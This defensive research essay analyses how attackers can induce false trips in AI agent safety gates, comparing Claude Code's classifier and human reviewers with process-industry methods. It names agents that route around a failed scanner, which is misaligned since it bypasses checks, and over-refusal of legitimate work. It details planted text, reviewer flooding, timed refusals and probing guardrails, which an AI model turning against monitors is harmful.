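An attacker may gain little by forcing Fable 5 to hand a request to another model. In Trajectory Labs' hijacking tests with Claude Code's classifier on, no attempt succeeded against Fable 5 or Opus 5, which takes over its biology requests, so forcing a switch between them would have gained the attacker nothing measurable. The reported results don't include Opus 4.8, which takes over requests about offensive cybersecurity. The switch also isn't stealthy, because the user gets a notice.

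Opus 5 has the same kind of fallback, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how users can turn it off. With the fallback off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Turning it off avoids the downgrade but makes it easier for someone else to halt the conversation. This is the same choice between fail-open and fail-closed, except that failing open here gives a weaker answer instead of allowing an unreviewed action.

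People also downgrade models manually after a refusal. When a model refused to help Hugging Face investigate its breach, the company moved the work to a model with fewer restrictions. No attacker is known to have caused that refusal, but an attacker who could cause one could push defenders towards a model with weaker guardrails, which would then read the attacker's files.

#### An agent that works around the failure

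An agent can also downgrade its own protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an attacker who makes a protective tool fail, such as one that scans a document before the agent uploads it. The agent still tries to finish the user's task, so it looks for another way, which may skip the scan. A filter for planted instructions won't catch this, because nobody told the agent to skip anything.

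Agents respond to blocks much as they respond to a broken scanner, though a broken scanner isn't a trip. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. When Claude Code blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the boundary. The classifier then has to judge each time whether the new path is safer or just different.

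### Three blocks and a human

If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, the decision goes back to the user. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. The backstop looks less reassuring given Anthropic's own study, in which paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. Testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked and blocked only six that it allowed.

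An attacker who expects the classifier to block a dangerous command might therefore prefer to have a person decide. This isn't easy, because the attacker would first have to steer the agent into three blocked actions. A user who has just seen three blocks may also be more alert than the testers, who saw the dangerous command in the middle of routine prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this.

An easier route is to annoy users until they turn the gate off. According to Anthropic, about half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. The software ignores the broad rules while the classifier is on but applies them again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.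 This is similar to plant operators bypassing a function that trips too often, and with an agent, an attacker could cause those trips.

#### Careful with code, careless with prompts

Developers who review code carefully can still neglect permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Their code review may not catch a harmful action, since reading a password file, for example, may leave no trace in the finished code.

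In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also face more prompts, so this doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless. But the result suggests that warnings alone won't stop developers from approving without close review. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative.

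The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, such as a script's name but not what the script would do. Anthropic finds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans probably need changing more often than commands do, but the gap also suggests that users pay more attention when a prompt gives them useful information.

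The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust, which is a problem for permission systems that learn from past decisions. A system that learned from such approvals would stop prompting for the actions that people had stopped checking. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many harmless prompts of one kind before a dangerous one, though this is only a theoretical argument.

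### Alarm floods in control rooms

Control rooms had this problem long before AI agents did. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage effectively. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

The threshold seems cautious. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports two experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, students on a pipeline simulator handled each alarm as quickly at ten alarms per ten minutes as at one, but they slowed down at twenty. In the second, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes, taking about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 26 seconds each, a person can clear only about 23 alarms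 in ten minutes, so a queue formed at 30.

The professionals kept up with the more urgent alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones. An attacker could exploit that by making the dangerous case look low-priority. The operators had no other work during the experiment, so operators in a real control room can probably keep up with fewer alarms.

Real accidents have involved much higher rates. In 1994, staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's safety regulator, HSE. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes, including the excessive alarms and attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down.

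HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for industry, describes explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 that killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. During one incident the operators received 8,500 alarms, about twelve a minute. But investigators found that the operators also routinely ignored alarms on ordinary days, when there were 300 to 400. That is two or three every ten minutes, close to the average of 2.3 that Chemical Processing cites from a study of 37 operator consoles. The operators had enough time to look at alarms at that rate, but had presumably learned that most weren't worth looking at.

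An attacker can defeat a human reviewer in two ways. Many false trips at once use up the reviewer's time, while a steady few over a longer period give the reviewer less reason to check each one. The second method is slower but would be harder to notice, because each case resembles an ordinary false trip.

Sorting alarms by priority is the usual remedy, but the results are mixed. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* found that grouping alarms by priority helped students more than professionals. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a control-room experiment on alarm prioritisation in which one group was faster and more accurate in one scenario, while the other had the lower error rate.

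### One reviewer and ninety cases an hour

Suppose a company sends every blocked action to one reviewer, who can clear 60 cases an hour. Without an attack, 30 cases arrive each hour, so the reviewer is busy half the time. An attacker then induces 60 more trips an hour.

Now 90 cases arrive each hour and the reviewer clears 60, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After two hours there are 60 cases waiting, and a new one has to wait an hour. After an eight-hour shift there are 240, and the wait is four hours. In general, if honest trips arrive at rate $h$, the attacker adds $a$ and the reviewer clears $c$, the wait for a new case after time $t$ is:

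$$W(t) = \frac{(h + a - c)\,t}{c} \qquad \text{when } h + a > c$$

The damage also outlasts the attack. If the attacker stops after two hours, the backlog shrinks by only 30 cases an hour, so the reviewer needs another two hours to catch up.

A smaller attack also causes delays, because real cases arrive irregularly. In the standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying handling times, the average time from arrival to decision is $1/(c - h - a)$ as long as the reviewer can keep up. If the attacker adds just 25 cases an hour, this average rises from two minutes to twelve, even though the reviewer still has enough capacity to handle every case.

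The reviewer can avoid the backlog by working faster, but reviewing 90 cases an hour leaves 40 seconds for each instead of 60. If one in 100 honest trips is warranted, the attack also lowers the share of warranted cases to one in 300.

A time limit makes the choice of default matter again. If cases expire after 30 minutes, the backlog stops growing once the wait reaches that length, but from then on about a third of all cases expire before anyone reviews them. A fail-open default lets these actions go ahead, while a fail-closed default keeps them all blocked, including the legitimate ones.

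A second reviewer would double the capacity to 120 an hour, enough to handle this attack. The attacker might then plant more text, which probably costs much less than another reviewer's salary. How well the example fits a real company depends mostly on whether one attacker can cause 60 trips an hour without anyone noticing that the trips share a source. No published case shows such a deliberate flood against the reviewers of an AI agent.

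### Getting the user punished

A lockout or a report to the authorities harms the user directly, and that harm may be all an attacker with a grudge wants. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have a similar weakness, since anyone who knows the username can lock out the owner.

For AI systems, the case that an attacker can gain from what happens after a stop rests mostly on argument. The incident in which a startup founder's agents reportedly locked the founder out shows that a lockout can hit the wrong person, but nothing in the published account suggests that an outsider caused it. However, Fable's checks cover files and web results, so text planted by a stranger can trip a classifier in the user's own session. If the provider counted such trips against the account, a reviewer would have to find out where the text came from, and a record that showed only which rule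 had tripped would make the victim look guilty.

Something similar happened on a small scale to the agent that a Wikipedia editor stopped with Anthropic's test string. By the agent's account, its operator at first blamed it. The operator needed twelve hours to find the cause, even with only one agent to look after. A provider with thousands of flagged accounts would probably spend far less time on each.

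### What a refusal gives away

An attacker can also use a model's refusal to find vulnerabilities in what the model is examining. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* calls this guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. If a model reviews a program without complaint but refuses to discuss one function, that function may be exploitable. CrowdStrike presents this as a method for defenders, but it would work just as well for an attacker who has the code.

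The signal can be useful even if most of the refusals are false trips. Suppose a hypothetical program has 1,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, and a model refuses to discuss nine of those ten and 10% of the rest. Only one in twelve of its 108 refusals points to a real vulnerability, but the attacker has cut the search from 1,000 functions to 108 and lost just one of the ten targets. The method fails if the model refuses because of the general subject rather than the flaw, as models often did with the student defenders, because it would then refuse to discuss vulnerable and sound functions alike.

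Refusals can also reveal how a system defends itself. The security company Mindgard reports that 40 prompts were enough to tell whether each of 162 AI configurations had a guardrail, and that it could usually distinguish a guardrail's block from the model's own refusal. That distinction tells an attacker which of the two to try to bypass. Sometimes the system discloses the source of a refusal directly. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that a classifier's refusal identifies the policy area concerned.

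Keeping quiet about the stop would deny attackers this information, but honest users need it to fix their requests. Without it, they also can't notice false trips, which was the objection to Fable's hidden safeguards.

If planted text hijacks an agent in Claude Code, the agent still receives the reason for each block and can use it to disguise its next attempt. The classifier's miss rate was 11% in the study with paid testers. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time, and at least one of twenty, the limit for a whole session, about 90% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that has detected a danger once will probably detect it again, which lowers these figures, but an agent that learns from each explanation raises them.

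## Which process-industry methods carry over to agents, and which fail?

Methods that require people to set limits, keep records and control exceptions carry over to agents fairly well, but those that calculate a failure probability by assuming independent, random faults mostly do not. AI models that monitor an agent's actions tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and an attacker can choose when those mistakes happen.

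| Method | What it assumes | Does an AI monitor meet the assumption? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated maximum for each failure rate | An agreed definition of failure | Yes, if someone writes one | Carries over |
| Integrity levels | Random faults or provably sound software, and a known demand rate | No | Fails as a grade |
| Voting | Independent errors, each less likely than not | Partly, and not under attack | Helps only against accidents |
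| Independent layers | Layers that fail for different reasons | Rarely for two models, more often for a model and a rule | Carries over if the layers really differ |
| Proof tests | A fixed component | No | Carries over with a different schedule |
| Managed bypasses | People know when a protection is off | Yes, if the software records it | Carries over |
| Self-diagnosis | Faults that the equipment can detect in itself | For crashes, not for wrong verdicts | Carries over in part |

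### Limits that someone has to define

Setting a maximum for each failure rate is the easiest method to transfer. IEC 61511 requires a maximum rate for false trips. A company that runs agents could likewise set, before release, the maximum share of dangerous actions a gate may miss and the maximum share of harmless ones it may block. This method works whether or not faults are random.

The result can depend on how failure is defined, though. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four models as judges of 1,119 agent actions, 560 of them dangerous. A judge could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a request for review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. So this judge would meet a 5% limit on missed dangerous actions only if somebody does the reviews.

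Limiting the miss rate also doesn't limit harm. In a plant, the expected accident rate is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and engineers can estimate the demand rate from operating history. With an agent, an attacker can raise the demand rate. Suppose the agent's gate misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the agent attempts one such action a month, about one a year gets through. If an attacker causes a hundred attempts a day, ten a day get through, even though the gate is still within its limit.

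*Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL*, by the consultancy Risknowlogy, describes a scale that the standards lack, which grades safety functions by how much a false trip costs. In one example, the scale runs from level 1 (€100,000 to €500,000) to level 6 (€20 million to €50 million), though each company sets its own bands. Grading by consequence suits agents, because a false trip may waste a few seconds in one job and wreck a database in another. But Risknowlogy calculates the level a system achieves from internal failures alone. For an agent, that would leave out false demands, which probably cause most of its false trips.

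### Can an AI monitor have an integrity level?

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts SIL 4, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The gap is real, but the first figure is a rate per hour and the second is a share of answers. If the error rate is treated as a miss rate, 80–99% accuracy would be a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.2 to 0.01, which ranges from too unreliable for SIL 1 to the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

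Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, raises the more basic objection that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design faults behind them. Hardware fails at random as parts break down, so engineers can measure how often it fails. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same fault causes the same failure whenever the conditions recur, and only a design change removes it.

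The standards partly accept this by letting software developers meet a SIL through increasingly rigorous methods, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), instead of measuring random failures. According to Khlaaf, AI models can't meet a SIL this way either, because many of these methods don't work on them. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so even a flawless design process provides little evidence about the model's behaviour.

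The argument for probability targets is that they tie the strength of a protection to what is at stake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes SILs and nuclear risk assessment as models for this reason. Systematic faults can also be given a probability. A deterministic program that misjudges 3% of the dangerous actions it meets has a miss rate of 3%, because chance enters through the inputs it receives.

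A monitor's miss rate depends on both the monitor and the inputs it receives, so somebody has to specify those inputs. Khlaaf recommends an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. A miss rate measured within such a domain is useful for accidents, but it doesn't hold for an attacker, who looks for inputs that the test left out.

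High safety integrity levels (SILs) also take many test cases to demonstrate. If a monitor is tested on 29 independent dangerous cases and misses none of them, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.1, the limit for SIL 1. SIL 2 takes 299 cases and SIL 3 about 3,000. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 52 real dangerous actions, so even a perfect score would have supported only SIL 1.

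Companies can still require stricter gates for payments than for file searches. But they shouldn't call the result a safety integrity level (SIL), because that would suggest evidence that nobody has for an AI monitor.

### Three monitors and a vote

Suppose three monitors check every action. Each has a 2% chance of flagging a harmless action and a 20% chance of missing a dangerous one, and their errors are independent. An attacker then finds text that has an 80% chance of tripping each monitor.

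| Voting | False trips, no attack | Misses, no attack | False trips under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 1oo3 | 5.9% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 2oo3 | 0.12% | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| 3oo3 | 0.0008% | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Without an attack, two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting is the obvious choice, as it is in a plant. Compared with a single monitor, it cuts false trips by a factor of about seventeen and nearly halves misses. Under attack, however, it trips more often than a single monitor would.

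The reason is simple algebra. If each monitor trips falsely with probability $q$, a 2oo3 vote trips falsely with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. The difference from a single monitor is:

$$(3q^2 - 2q^3) - q = q(1-q)(2q-1)$$

This is negative only if $q$ is below one half. A majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it reduces false trips when they are rare and increases them when they are common. Adding monitors strengthens both effects. With eleven monitors and the same attack, a majority vote would trip 98.8% of the time.

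Two-out-of-three voting can increase false trips when each monitor is wrong more than half the time. Engineers can normally ignore this because no pressure transmitter gives false readings that often, but an attacker's text can easily push an agent's monitors past that point. Requiring all three monitors to agree reduces the false-trip rate under attack to 51.2%, but the gate then misses almost half of all dangerous actions when there is no attack.

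### What happens to beta

The calculation above assumed that monitors err independently, but AI monitors don't. Yang found that two judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and that 5.2% of the actions got past both. Independent errors would have produced a figure of 1.1%. In the beta model that engineers use for common-cause failures, these results correspond to a β of about 46%, while Hauge and colleagues recommend 11–20% for oil and gas equipment.

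A β of 46% removes most of the benefit of voting. In the example, it raises the 1oo3 miss rate from 0.8% to 9.4%. If false alarms are equally correlated, which can't be determined from Yang's data on misses, the 2oo3 false-trip rate rises from 0.12% to 0.96%, about half the rate of a single monitor.

Models' errors are also correlated in other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

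Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of these joint failures, though none of these studies isolates its effect. Developers draw on much the same text and train their models to refuse much the same things. But some cases are harder than others, and hard cases would make even unrelated monitors fail together. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty is measured, and warns against treating the rest as proof of a shared mechanism.

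Using better models may not reduce shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more correlated in their errors. Using models from different vendors isn't reliable either. A judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, was about as closely coupled to Yang's other judges as they were to one another.

An attacker changes both the size of β and what it means. For hardware, β is an average over the causes that happen to arise, such as corrosion or a bad maintenance procedure. An attacker instead looks for a cause that all the monitors share. In Li and colleagues' experiments, planted documents that made one model refuse also worked on others. For a text that trips every monitor, β is effectively 1.

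#### Counting sources instead of votes

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) therefore replaced β with a list of the groups of monitors that an attack can fool together. The experiment used twelve monitors to approve an agent's payments. Each monitor used one of four small models to check the payment against one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's record of the vendor, or the vendor's web portal. All twelve also read the agent's note justifying the payment.

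Forged evidence got monitors to approve a fraud only if they read the forged source, so the misses stayed in one group. Persuasive text in the note got monitors to block correct payments whatever source they read, so these induced trips spread across groups.

Zanolini used this to design a rule that approves a payment if the monitors that vote for it have read at least two different sources between them. On new data that included attacks, the rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 57.1% for a simple majority vote and 7.4% for the best rule based on counting or weighting votes. The two-source rule and the best vote-based rule approved the same share of frauds, about 0.1%.

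Zanolini found a limit to the rule in a test planned in advance. One text led ten of the twelve monitors to block correct payments, and the two that still approved had both read the invoice. The gate then could not distinguish a correct payment under attack from a fraud with a forged invoice. Adding a thirteenth monitor solved this for every attack in the experiment, because it was an ordinary program that compared the payment with the vendor record and could not be influenced by persuasive text.

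Stronger models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored all the texts written for the small models, and Gemini 4 Argon followed one, but DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked 45% of the correct payments targeted through the note. But Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the evidence contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none.

Voting can still work against an attacker if the votes are based on different evidence. Payments are a favourable case because three records can confirm the correct amount and account number, but there is often no second record of whether a user wanted a folder deleted.

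### Do humans and AI make different mistakes?

If models fail together, a human reviewer is the obvious candidate for an independent channel. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that human and AI errors are largely uncorrelated because a model doesn't get tired or used to danger. It calculates that a person who misses 20% of hazards and a model that misses 30% would together miss only 6%, but it multiplies the two rates to get that figure, which assumes independence instead of testing it.

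Human and model errors are usually positively correlated, but less strongly than the errors of two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and models at spotting AI-generated legal evidence. Correctness correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between a person and a model, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a fairly strong positive correlation between human and model errors in forecasting. Prompts meant to make the model err differently from people turned the correlation negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task.

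Even a modest correlation matters. For two reviewers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both miss is:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, Radpour's pair misses 11.5% of hazards, which is nearly twice the 6% in the table but still far fewer than the person misses alone.

A second reviewer can add little even when its errors are only weakly correlated with the first reviewer's. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers missed 110 of those 116. Independent errors would have produced about 100 shared misses, so the correlation is only about 0.09. Adding the testers to the classifier would still have caught only six more commands, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

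People also become less independent once they see the AI's answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of items. Simply combining their judgements improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

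*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors using language models, treats the overlap between human and model errors as specific to one task, mix of cases, model version and way of working. That seems right. "Weakly correlated" is a fair description of the errors people and models make when they judge separately, but a company can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong without measuring the overlap in its own work.

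### Layers of different kinds

Process plants put several protections between a hazard and an accident. Hauge and colleagues note that Norwegian petroleum rules require "sufficient independence" between these protections. For agents, the best evidence of near-independence comes from pairing a model with ordinary software.

Yang also tested a layer of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would do as well as the real ones:

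$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

$P_{\text{joint}}$ is the chance that all layers miss, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. If a request for review counts as a miss, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules combined with one judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1.

A layer has to catch dangerous actions as well as fail independently of the other layers. The same rules missed 52.9% of actions of a type they didn't target, such as changes to cloud services. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but didn't improve a stack of three judges, because the judges already caught every additional action the new rules caught. The rules and judges were also much less independent on dangerous code from another research team. Nobody was attacking the gates in these tests, but someone who knows the rules can write a command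 that matches none of them.

Where a rule does cover the danger, it can be better than any probability. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents without guardrails broke software-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs. Enforcing the rules in software made these violations impossible, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

False trips accumulate across layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards one at a time and estimated that together they would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the full stack refused 83%. One possible reason is that some layers alter the prompt before it reaches the next. A designer who adds layers to reduce misses should measure false trips on the whole stack.

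### Proof tests for something that doesn't wear out

Process plants repeat proof tests because equipment develops new faults between tests. A model doesn't wear out, so if a monitor and its inputs haven't changed, a second test six months later finds only the faults that a larger first test would have found.

But the model behind an agent can change, and so can the conditions of use. During Yang's tests, requests for Claude Opus 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of these the only sign was a field in the record of each call. An engineer would stop trusting last year's test of a valve if the manufacturer sometimes swapped the valve overnight. Conditions of use also matter. One judge, recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet both times, raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one collection and on 76 in another.

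Proof tests carry over, but their timing should depend more on changes than on the calendar. A new model version, prompt, tool or published attack warrants a new test. The test also needs more cases than a valve test, because a monitor that catches one dangerous command may miss a slightly different one, while a valve that closes once will probably close again. Some of the cases should be harmless, because a monitor can drift towards false trips as easily as towards misses.

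Human approval needs testing too. One way is to slip a dangerous command in among a reviewer's ordinary prompts, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. This is in effect a proof test of the reviewer.

### Switching a gate off

Managed bypasses transfer almost unchanged, since they don't rest on any theory of how faults arise. Plant staff have to know which protection is off and who switched it off, and make sure it comes back on. The equivalent for an agent is an exemption that covers a narrow set of actions, leaves a record and expires automatically.

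Current practice is looser, with about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions starting in a mode that skips all permission checks. If the classifier covered all other sessions and missed 17% of dangerous actions there, its published rate, and if dangerous actions were equally common in both groups, the overall miss rate would be about 38%. Most of these misses would come from sessions that skip the checks, so getting people to leave the classifier on would help more than improving it.

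### Self-diagnosis and the Triton attack

A modern safety controller constantly checks itself, and an AI monitor's software can do some of the same checks, such as detecting a reply that is late, unreadable or from the wrong model version. But it can't detect a well-formed verdict that is wrong. Running a second copy of the same model would reveal few of these errors, because both copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

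The monitor's own confidence isn't a reliable measure either. When Zanolini used an automated search to write persuasive text aimed at Claude Opus 5.5, the model's stated probability rose from 0.34 to 0.84 on one target, but its verdicts didn't change to match.

Self-diagnosis in a plant has caught an attack it was not designed to detect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment over Triton, the malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The indictment alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and others installed Triton to stop the safety controllers from protecting the plant while everything looked normal. The attack instead caused two emergency shutdowns.

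FireEye, the security firm that investigated, found that the controllers shut the process down when program code failed a validation check between redundant processors (quoted in CircleID, 2017). The shutdown exposed the malware. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) gives the same account. The plant was well designed but also lucky, since a more careful attacker might have passed the check.

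The Triton attackers could have caused a shutdown much more easily. FireEye, quoted by TechTarget, pointed out that they could have issued a halt command but kept trying to install working code instead. Anyone with that much access to a safety system can cause a false trip at any time. A false trip would also be expensive for the plant, since the shutdown during the Triton attack stopped operations for more than a week, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*.

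The first shutdown, in June 2017, did not expose the attack. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) quotes Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the response, as saying that Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, took the shutdown for a mechanical failure. That gave the attackers two more months, until a second shutdown in August affected six controllers. Schneider disputes the criticism, saying it received only processors whose memory had been erased when they lost power, so it could not have found the malware.

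Whoever was to blame, the episode shows the danger of treating every unexplained trip as a random fault. The trip was a warning, but people repaired the equipment and restarted the plant. An agent's operator who clears a strange refusal and reruns the job may be making the same mistake.

### Why an average rate fails against an attacker

The usual calculation of the spurious trip rate (STR) assumes that false demands arrive at a constant average rate, independently of one another and of what the plant is doing. With a constant rate, engineers can calculate the availability lost to spurious trips by multiplying the STR by the average downtime per trip.

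Suppose an agent has 12 accidental false trips a year and each takes an hour to clear. It is out of action for 12 of 8,760 hours, so its availability is 99.86%. An attacker then finds a text that trips the gate and, for one day, plants it again after every restart. This adds 24 trips. Availability over the year is still high, at about 99.6%, but the agent does nothing for that whole day. If the agent's job is to help contain break-ins, the attacker will choose the day of the break-in so that the agent can't respond.

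The average false-trip rate is accurate, but the operator can't use it to predict whether the agent will work when it matters, because the attacker chooses when to induce refusals.

Past data don't reliably predict the rate of induced trips. A gate may run for years without one and then have dozens in a week because somebody published a text that works. The trips also aren't independent, because one planted text can cause a series of them, as the string on the Wikipedia talk page did. The rate doesn't stay constant after the operator responds either, since an attacker whose text stops working can try another.

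The spurious trip rate (STR) is still worth calculating for accidental false trips. For trips induced by an attacker, an operator learns more from asking who can write to the inputs the gate reads, and how long one planted text could keep the agent from working.

### What IEC 61511 now requires

Process safety now faces much the same questions. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, published the year before the Triton shutdowns, added two requirements on deliberate attack. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) explains both and suggests a way to meet them.

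Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and every device connected to it. The assessment must describe the threats, the weaknesses they could exploit, the possible consequences and how likely these are, and identify what further protection the plant needs. Clause 11.2.12 requires the system to be designed to withstand the risks identified. Cusimano and Gale stress that a SIL rating doesn't make a system immune to attack, so relying on the rating alone could give operators a false sense of security.

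The standard doesn't require an attack rate for the PFD formula, and no database records how often safety systems are attacked, so there would be nothing to base one on. Cusimano and Gale therefore rank attacks by relative likelihood instead of calculating each likelihood as they would for equipment faults.

A "cyber PHA" adapts the process hazard analysis (PHA) that plants already use for accidents. Specialists first visit the site to check what is connected to the safety system, since this may differ from the drawings. Then people from operations, engineering, IT and safety meet in a workshop. They start with a bad outcome and work backwards to who could cause it and through which weakness. They score each scenario by severity and likelihood and recommend countermeasures for the worst. The outcomes include lost production, so the analysis covers attackers who only want to stop the plant.

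This method carries over to agents better than any of the formulas, because it doesn't require faults to be random or the demand rate to be known. A team could list everything a gate reads, who can write to each item, and what a stop would do at each stage of the job. Scoring the threats would take judgement, so two teams might rank them differently. The list would also go out of date faster than a plant's, because someone can connect an agent to a new mailbox in minutes, and anyone who can email that mailbox can then reach the gate.

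## How can agents be made harder to trip falsely without missing real dangers?

Agents can be made harder to trip falsely mostly by limiting what untrusted text can reach and by making each stop easy to recover from. Making a gate less sensitive lets more dangers through, and training it to tell harmless text from harmful has had mixed results. Several of the defences exist only as designs, and hardly any tests have involved someone trying to make the agent stop.

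### A package that the scanner won't read

Suppose a company has a language model check every new software package before its own developers can install it. An attacker publishes a package with text about weapons in a comment above the malicious code, as in the worm of June 2026. When the company's software sends the file to the model, the provider's filter trips. The software receives a refusal instead of a report, but it still has to record a result.

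If it records "clean", the attacker gets the package installed for the price of one comment.

If it records "malicious", the malware's author gains nothing, but others can abuse the rule. Anyone who can get a comment into a legitimate package, perhaps by contributing a small improvement, can have that package blocked. Security and biology software may also contain such text for good reasons.

The third option is to mark the file "not examined". Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a null result and sending the file to static analysis (which inspects code without running it), a sandbox (which runs it in isolation) or a person. The security company Zscaler likewise advises escalating a file when a scanner refuses it, and never treating the refusal as a reason to clear the file.

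Suppose 10 malicious and 20 honest packages trip the filter in a month, and the other methods catch 90% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of honest packages:

| Refusal recorded as | Malicious packages let in | Honest packages blocked | Extra examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Not examined | 1 | 1 | 30 |

Treating a refusal as "not examined" does well on both counts, but one malicious package still gets in. A company that rarely needs new packages might sensibly prefer to block them all. The attacker also keeps some influence, because the refusal moves the file from a model, which is good at reading scrambled code, to methods that may be worse at it. Someone who publishes 1,000 junk packages with the same comment creates 1,000 more examinations. Static analysis and a sandbox can handle that volume but a human reviewer can't, so a person should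 review only the packages that the automated checks leave unresolved.

Zscaler also recommends a cooldown period in which nobody can install a newly released package. This gives the slower methods time to finish, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

Cohen also recommends enclosing the file in a marked block and telling the model that everything inside is data. That makes the model less likely to follow instructions planted in the file, but it probably won't prevent this refusal, since the provider's filter evaluates the whole input. Removing comments before the model gets the code might prevent it, and Python ignores comments anyway. The attacker could respond by moving the text into function names, as in the browser-fingerprinting script.

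### Reasons that software can read

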